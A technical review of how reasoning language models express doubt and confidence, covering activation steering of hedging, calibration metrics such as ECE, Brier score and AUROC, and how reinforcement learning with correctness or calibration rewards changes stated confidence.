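# Steering Expressed Uncertainty and Abstention in Reasoning Models

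## How models voice doubt, how confidence is scored and what steering does

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In the trace and after it, these models write phrases of doubt, estimate how likely their answers are to be right, and sometimes decline to answer. People use these signals to decide which answers to trust, so it matters whether the signals track actual errors.

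Activation steering can change how a model expresses doubt without retraining it. A researcher finds a vector in the model's internal state that corresponds to some property of the output, such as how much the model hedges, and adds a multiple of that vector while the model generates text. The method takes little compute and often has a visible effect. It is much harder to establish whether the steered model expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong, mostly because this is difficult to measure.

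### Hedges, figures and refusals

In an invented example, a user asks a reasoning model when the iron bridge at Kelsham opened and requests a confidence figure. The trace reads: "The railway reached Kelsham in 1871, so the bridge is probably a little later. I have a date of 1874, but I am not sure whether that is the bridge or the station." The final answer is "1874, 70% confident". On another run, the model might end with "I do not have reliable information about this bridge" and give no year.

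Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the amount of doubt in a phrase as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it. A figure such as "70%" is a stated confidence. Refusing to answer is abstention, a term that also covers asking the user to clarify the question, for example by saying which bridge they mean. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write a reasoning model's output as a triple (r, a, c), for trace, answer and confidence. The model produces c last, conditioned on both the trace and the answer.

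A model's hedges, confidence figures and refusals may not all reflect the same underlying quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested part of this on five small Qwen2.5 models, none of them reasoning models. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. They set a rank correlation of 0.60 in advance as the threshold for a stable underlying quantity. The number and the label correlated at 0.13, the label and the pass decision at 0.25, and the number and the pass decision at −0.07.

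Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the same model passed when it had the choice. Under that scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so passing contradicts a stated confidence of 90% or more. Larger models may be more consistent, but an experiment that changes one form of expressed uncertainty has to measure the others separately to show that they changed too.

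### Uncertainty inside the model

Internal uncertainty is an estimate researchers make from the model's activations, token probabilities or the disagreement between its samples. The text of the answer may not show any of this uncertainty.

Token entropy is the estimate that takes the least compute. At each step the model assigns a probability p to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the entropy of that distribution is H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) average H over the whole reasoning trace, since a sum would grow with the length of the trace. Token entropy is a flawed measure of uncertainty because it also rises when the model could phrase the same fact in several ways.

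Semantic entropy deals with that defect. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to the same question, group answers that imply each other, and take the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples on the Kelsham bridge give 1874 six times, 1871 three times and 1880 once. The semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten gave 1874 in different words, it would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not detect errors a model makes consistently. If training data contained the wrong date, the model may repeat it every time, and the semantic entropy would again be zero.

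A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations without changing them. Researchers might train one to predict whether the model's answer will be right, or whether repeated samples will disagree. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe to predict disagreement, but in nine of eleven factual-recall settings, at the layer where the probe first became informative, it did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. Such a probe may only be detecting wording that is typical of obscure questions.

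Braun and colleagues tested how well these estimates work on reasoning models, using Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks. They measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The figure was 67% for average token entropy and 68% for semantic entropy. Counting the generated tokens reached 69%, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Among answers of similar length, the token count fell to 52%, close to chance, while the two entropies lost less than two points each. The entropies therefore carry information beyond length, but they still put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. A steering method that matches expressed doubt to internal uncertainty will have the same error rate.

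### Finding a direction and adding it

Steering depends on how a transformer, the network design behind these models, stores its intermediate results. For each token, the network keeps a vector with hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. An experimenter can steer the model by adding a vector to the stream, just as a layer does. Steering also assumes that a property such as hedging varies along a roughly straight line in this space.

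The usual way to find that line is a difference in means. The researcher collects one set of texts with the property and one without it, runs the model on both, and records the activations h at a chosen layer and token position. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common but keeps any other difference between them. If all the hedged answers came from hard questions, v will mix hedging with difficulty. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, guard against this by posing each question under eleven framings and subtracting within each question. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes it, *activation addition* uses a single contrasting pair of prompts, while *contrastive activation addition* averages over many.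 Ji and colleagues used a method of this kind to obtain a direction for hedging, and Miao and Ungar used one to obtain a direction for stated confidence.

Steering then replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the output towards the h₊ set and a negative α pushes it away.

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and average (3, 1) on hedged texts and (1, 1) on plain ones. The difference is v = (2, 0). Adding v at a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (1.5, 4) to (2.5, 4). The second coordinate, which carries something unrelated to hedging, does not change.

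The layer where a steering vector is applied determines what it can influence. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, estimated the effect of candidate directions at every layer of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that it peaked in the middle layers. They avoided the earliest layers, where the candidates mostly tracked which token was present. The best steering strength also depends on the layer. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language a model replies in, a strength of 1 was enough in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering in the early layers made the output incoherent.

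Researchers have to choose token positions both when they average activations and when they add the vector. Venhoff and colleagues included the token just before each passage of doubt in their averages, reasoning that the model turns towards the behaviour at that point. Miao and Ungar compared adding the vector at the last token of the prompt, at every token of the answer, and at both together, and got the most stable results from the answer tokens. Where the vector is added matters more in a reasoning model, because adding it throughout the trace can change the working and, through it, the answer. Adding it only where the model writes its confidence figure leaves both unchanged.

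Strength is hard to compare between papers because they scale v differently. Miao and Ungar rescale v to the average length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 means a vector half as long as the average activation. Braun and colleagues scale v to the length of each individual activation. If an experiment leaves v at its raw length, a strength of 0.5 is not measured relative to the activations.

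Ablation removes a direction from the activations, whereas steering adds to it. The operation is h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length one. In the two-dimensional example, (1.5, 4) and (2.5, 4) both become (0, 4), because ablation sets every activation's component along the direction to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether it is necessary. The study applied ablation at all 80 layers of the model, because later layers can restore the component if it is removed at only one.

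*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation cannot control how strongly a behavior is expressed, and that nothing guarantees the model can use the resulting activation. In one model, ablation produced nonsense.

Both operations need a control, because almost any disturbance changes the text somewhat, and a steering result without one deserves some suspicion. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 replies but left the behaviour under study intact. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered sixteen models towards acting more readily, for instance by calling a software tool. Eleven moved significantly, but only four still passed when the researchers compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length and of directions at right angles to the steering vector.

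### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches one of two confidence figures to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Six of the ten answers are right, so the overall accuracy a is 0.6.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. For example, if two bins each hold half the answers and their gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. An ECE of zero means average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. The result depends on how the answers are binned. When Ghosh and colleagues went from 15 bins to 10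 on the same data, their probe's ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is calculated without bins. At 90% confidence, the four right answers add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 70%, the two right answers add 0.09 each and the three wrong ones add 0.49 each. The total over the ten answers is 2.50, so the Brier score is 0.25. Lower is better, but even an ideal forecaster rarely reaches zero. Wang and colleagues show that the expected score for an answer with probability p of being right cannot fall below p(1 − p).

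AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Suppose the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 70% in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the other 2. The ties count as 5, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

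If all ten answers get the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy of 60%, they fall into one bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. With accuracy a, the Brier score is a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a², which simplifies to a(1 − a), here 0.24. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 70%, as stated | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
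| Every figure lowered by 20 points | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant figure scores better than the original figures on ECE and the Brier score, but it cannot help a user choose which answers to double-check. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant figure has perfect calibration and no discrimination. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a degenerate case and therefore recommends reading ECE together with AUROC.

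The middle row is closer to what a steering experiment may produce. Taking 20 points off every confidence figure halves the ECE and improves the Brier score but leaves the ranking unchanged. A paper that reported only the first two columns could present the model as having become better at judging its own answers.

A decomposition from weather forecasting explains the Brier column. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, resolution is how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. For the original figures, the score is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25. Lowering every figure by 20 points cuts reliability to 0.01 and leaves resolution unchanged. With the constant figure, both terms are zero.

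Real models come close to the constant case. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement between samples on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After recalibration, stated confidence had a better ECE than sampling agreement, 0.033 against 0.068, mostly because it stayed near the average success rate. But its resolution was half that of sampling agreement, and its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. Choosing between the two signals by ECE would therefore have meant picking the one that separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

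### Wording, threshold or match

Steering could change the wording of doubt, the threshold at which a model doubts or declines, or the match between doubt and error.

Wording is the easiest thing to change. The Kelsham trace might go from "probably a little later" to "I really cannot be certain, but perhaps a little later". Counting hedges would show a large effect, but the user would still get the same answer, 1874, and the same stated confidence, 70%.

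A threshold shift makes the model doubt or decline more often everywhere, or less often everywhere, without separating the cases any better. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, gives it a precise form. Following *AgentAbstain* (2026), call it a hit when the model declines a question that it should decline, and a false alarm when it declines one that it should have answered. With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function, there are two quantities:

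d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, is a measure of discrimination. The criterion, c, is the threshold, and a high c means that the model rarely declines.

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model declines 50 of the unanswerable ones and 16 of the answerable ones. Then d′ is about 1 and c is about 0.5. After steering, the model declines 84 unanswerable and 50 answerable questions. A test with only unanswerable questions would show a large improvement. But d′ is still about 1, c has moved to about −0.5, and the model still handles 134 of the 200 questions correctly. With this d′, the best possible threshold would give about 138.

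Dong and colleagues found this pattern when they steered five open models on a benchmark about when to call a tool. Mistral-Small-24B's rate of calling the tool rose from 37% to 55%, and its accuracy fell by three points. Across all five models, accuracy moved by at most four points in either direction. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, they also tried adding a constant to that word's score, which did as well as steering with a residual-stream vector in 19 of 20 comparisons. Reasoning was switched off in 39 of the 44 models in their wider survey, so the finding may differ for models that write a reasoning trace.

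An overall score can rise even while discrimination falls. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) tests steering along a fear direction in a model that grades building damage from images. Steering made the model much more likely to assign the "Red" grade, which it had seldom used even though 37 of the 65 test cases deserved it. Macro-F1, which averages performance across the grades, rose by 0.17, while d′, which measures discrimination, fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

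Steering with a fixed vector v should produce a threshold shift, because it moves every activation by the same amount along v (h′·v = h·v + α|v|²). Questions therefore keep the same order along v. This argument covers only one layer at one token. Later layers are nonlinear, and in a reasoning model extra doubt early in the trace may lead to a check that corrects the answer, so a fixed vector could still improve the match between doubt and error. Such an improvement would have to appear as a higher AUROC or d′, or as more correct answers.

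A more direct method is to vary the steering strength from question to question. Miao and Ungar do this by setting the stated confidence according to a probe's estimate of accuracy. Any gain in discrimination then has to come from the probe, since the steering vector only makes the model express that estimate in its text.

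## Does reasoning training make stated confidence better or worse?

Published studies reach opposite conclusions, in large part because they compare different things. Some compare models with different training, while others let one model think for longer. Some measure calibration and others discrimination. On the whole, thinking before answering makes stated confidence more informative, at least up to a point. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can push stated confidence towards 100%, and rising accuracy can hide this.

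### Opposite results from the same models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families. The models answered two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and four sets of multiple-choice problems, with 1,000 questions in each. They chose one of ten confidence grades, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

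Better accuracy does not explain the reasoning model's better calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 72% of the answers right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, while the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% right with an ECE of 0.042. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence grades.

All three exceptions were in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the nearest one. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. A missing answer is a real sign of error, but open questions don't provide it.

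Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared two of the same reasoning models with the same non-reasoning model and found no such benefit on factual questions. The developers of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B distilled it by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Skywork-OR1-32B is the same model after further reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues tested all three models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

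| Model | AIME: ECE | AIME: AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 |

In mathematics, both ECE and AUROC improved at each stage. On SimpleQA, calibration got worse with distillation and then recovered with reinforcement learning, a pattern Zeng and colleagues call U-shaped. The recovery was slight in the 14-billion-parameter models, where ECE rose from 0.625 to 0.719 and then fell to 0.705. AUROC barely changed at either size, so the models remained about as good at picking out their own errors. The U-shape therefore reflects changes in how high their stated confidence was overall.

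Both studies tested these models, so the training method cannot explain why they disagree about factual recall. The disagreement is probably due to the difficulty of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% right on TriviaQA and 7% on SimpleQA, and Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely stated a confidence below 55%. A model that rarely goes below 55% can look well calibrated on TriviaQA but will be very overconfident on SimpleQA.

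Zeng and colleagues also left unanswered questions out of their calibration scores. Reasoning models decline to answer far less often than non-reasoning models, so their scores cover more questions. On the factual questions that both kinds of 32-billion-parameter model attempted, distillation raised expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.591 to 0.640.

The recovery with reinforcement learning may not be general either. Yoon and colleagues found that the Skywork model had a slightly worse ECE than the distilled model on both factual sets (0.052 against 0.042 on TriviaQA), though its AUROC was slightly better. Zeng and colleagues report a large gain for the full-size DeepSeek-R1, whose ECE on SimpleQA was 0.324, against 0.515 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. But they acknowledge that R1 differs from V3 in more than reinforcement learning, and R1 also answered more questions correctly.

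### What a reward for correctness leaves out

Reasoning training usually uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 for anything else. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding only correctness encourages overconfident guessing. Suppose a model has no good evidence about the date of the Kelsham bridge, but its best guess, 1874, has a 30% chance of being right. A correct guess earns a reward of 1, the same as a carefully worked-out answer. Guessing therefore earns 0.3 on average, while "I do not know" always earns 0, so training favours the guess. The average reward is the same whether the model states 30% or 95% confidence.

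This explains why training would not correct an inflated confidence figure, but showing that training causes the inflation takes an experiment. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They asked the RLVR model for a confidence figure only at test time. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison by training Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. The table shows each model before and after RLVR.

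| Experiment and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other sets | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, other subjects | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

In the first row, the trained model's ECE fell on HotpotQA only because it got more answers right. It still got 37% of them wrong, and Damani and colleagues report an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that error rate would get exactly these values if it stated 100% confidence every time. On the other six sets, the error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.46. The trained model must therefore have been stating close to 100% on nearly every answer. By the same arithmetic,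 the untrained model's average confidence was about 93%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports the same drift in Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during RLVR, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for the Skywork model, whose AUROC on AIME was much higher than the distilled model's even though its accuracy was lower. Trace length may explain part of the difference. The RLVR model of Damani and colleagues wrote only 92 tokens on average on HotpotQA, whereas Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 32,000. But length probably doesn't explain all of it, because when Damani and colleagues prompted their RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its output grew to 224 tokens and its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

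Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compare training methods more cleanly in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher supervises traces that the student generates. However, they measured confidence from token probabilities and did not ask the models to state it.

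Which training method looks best depends on when the researchers measure confidence. Before the trace began, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32 against 0.59 for the untrained model. After the trace, its confidence was the most useful of the three models'. When the researchers sampled many traces per problem, kept the most confident tenth and took a majority vote, the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the fine-tuned model's fell from 59.8% to 54.4%.

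### Rewarding calibration directly

If the trouble is that the reward ignores confidence, the obvious remedy is to include it. Damani and colleagues do this in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

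p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Since p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. For the Kelsham guess, stating 30% gives 0.09 on average, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

A logarithmic penalty would not work in place of the Brier term. The same guess at an honest 30% confidence would earn about −0.31, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it is bounded.

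RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for RLVR. On the other six datasets, ECE was 0.21, about half that of the untrained model but still large. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When told to skip that analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, far below the 0.34 of the RLVR model that included one.

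Wang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but left its stated confidence clustered on a few high values. Before any calibration training, they sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the values clustered in the same way even when the answers were wrong. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's success rate differed by 39.1% between two mathematics benchmarks of different difficulty, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

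The reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model happens to produce. Treat each confidence value as an option that the model picks with probability π. In the analysis of Wang and colleagues, the push that training gives to an option is

π × (its expected reward − the average reward over all options)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" 99 times out of 100 and "30%" once. Saying "30%" earns a much better calibration reward, but the push towards it is only about 0.004 because the model says it so rarely (π = 0.01). If the model used both figures equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or about 25 times larger.

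Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values:

1. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and record the share that are right, s.
2. They replace the confidence figure in each response with a target, 0.5s + 0.5z. If 15 of the 50 responses are right, s is 0.3, so right responses get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. The average target is still 0.3.
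3. They draw equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1.
4. They train the model on the confidence figures of all responses, but on the reasoning and answers of right responses only, so that it does not learn to imitate mistakes.

Starting RLCR from this model instead of the original lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 in other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 in other subjects, and accuracy did not fall. Four other methods that reward calibration also improved on ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

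In other subjects, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning made the model less overconfident, cutting ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61.

Despite the clustering, RLCR raised AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.72 to 0.82 even without CalibSFT. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that confidence figures cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after explicit calibration training. A second cause, according to the paper, is that the model samples its confidence as text, so training can use the calibration error to adjust the figure only indirectly, through a single reward number. The paper's method, CREDO, replaces the written figure with a readout that training can adjust directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written figure but also uses the model's stated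 confidence in its reasoning.

### Thinking for longer without new training

Some of the best-known results in this debate involve no change in training. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied the length of a single model's reasoning trace, using R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They cut the trace off when it reached a token budget, or added the word "Wait" to make the model continue when it stopped early. Their 270 questions covered factual recall and mathematics.

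Without a reasoning trace, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56, close to chance. It rose to 0.80 with traces of 100 to 500 tokens, and up to 0.88 with longer ones. On factual questions, a budget of 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, though accuracy hardly changed. The model was still overconfident, with an average confidence of about 80% on wrong answers.

Podolak and Verma argue that the trace works like repeated sampling: the model writes out alternative answers, and its confidence figure summarises how much they disagree. In support, they found that a second model that read only the trace could predict the confidence figure fairly well. They also suggest that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty. That does not follow, since the model might have such an estimate but fail to express it without a trace. Stated confidence on factual questions was also somewhat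 informative without a trace.

Yoon and colleagues reached a similar view by cutting traces at eleven points and asking for an answer and a confidence each time. Calibration mostly improved steadily along the trace in the reasoning models, but showed no consistent trend in the non-reasoning models and sometimes got worse. They then gave non-reasoning models three examples of slow, self-correcting reasoning in the prompt, without any training. The ECE of GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Much of the reasoning models' advantage in the 33 combinations may therefore come from thinking before answering, which reasoning training makes routine.

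They also compared Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off, which holds the weights constant, and again found better calibration with thinking. This comparison needs some caution because the paper's tables give identical figures throughout for Qwen3 in thinking mode and QwQ, a different model, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

To find out which parts of the trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

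| Trace given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging words | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace worsened both calibration and discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Removing only the hedging words made the model more overconfident but improved discrimination. The model then stated either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and its 95% answers were mostly right. Hedges in a trace can evidently change the stated confidence, and they can affect calibration and discrimination differently.

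Calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models became more overconfident as effort rose, especially on questions they got wrong.

This seems to contradict Podolak and Verma, but they started with a model that did no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues started with one that was already reasoning. The set of questions the model gets wrong also changes. With extra effort it solves some of the easier ones, so the ones it still gets wrong may be those where it is most misled.

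Mei and colleagues also had models look for flaws in a finished trace and then give a new confidence for the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess how much confidence the panel's experts had assigned to each one. As the thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens and rose again to 41.7% at the maximum. These results show that longer thinking can distort a judgement about evidence. The paper is often cited for the claim that longer reasoning increases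 overconfidence, but the experiment did not measure how well a model estimates its own chance of being right.

A model that has found and checked a solution should be more confident than it was at the start, so a rise in confidence during the trace is not necessarily a fault. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before thinking, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after thinking, which estimates whether its particular answer is right.

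### Measurements on newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also shows an early gain followed by little or none. It tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, so these differences are not purely differences in calibration.

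The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse calibration when they asked for ranges instead of confidence figures. They had models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the model gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges did so only 9% to 44% of the time. With more reasoning effort, the models gave wider ranges that did not contain the true value significantly more often.

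Current models also differ in how they state confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence on almost every answer. When the evidence was easy to find, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 varied its stated confidence more. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Reasoning models therefore do not all state confidence near 100%, but comparing two companies' models cannot show which part of their training caused the difference.

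## Steering the language of doubt inside a reasoning trace

Adding a vector to a reasoning model's activations can fill its trace with phrases such as "maybe" and "I am not sure". Venhoff and colleagues did this with a vector derived from traces, and Braun and colleagues used directions built from individual words. Neither group measured whether the added doubt appears in wrong steps or answers. Even without steering, hedges are only a rough guide to errors and to the model's internal uncertainty.

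### What hedges track before steering

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the wording of each step in a trace with the model's internal confidence at that step. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. In the Kelsham trace, "The railway reached Kelsham in 1871" would score close to 1, and the sentence about confusing the bridge with the station would score much lower. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways:

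| Estimate | What it uses | Rank correlation with decisiveness, by step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | How sharply the next-token probabilities peak during the step | 0.45 |
| RCC | Token probabilities and hidden states, blended with the confidence of earlier steps | 0.21 |
| Sampling | The share of ten new continuations from the same point that agree with the step | 0.16 |

All three correlations are positive, so the wording carries some information. But the highest is with DeepConf, which is computed from the probabilities of the step's own tokens, including any hedging words. Many things can follow a word like "perhaps", so hedged text may get a low DeepConf score regardless of what the model knows. Sampling comes closer to measuring whether the model would reach the same step again, which is what a reader would want to know, but it has the lowest correlation.

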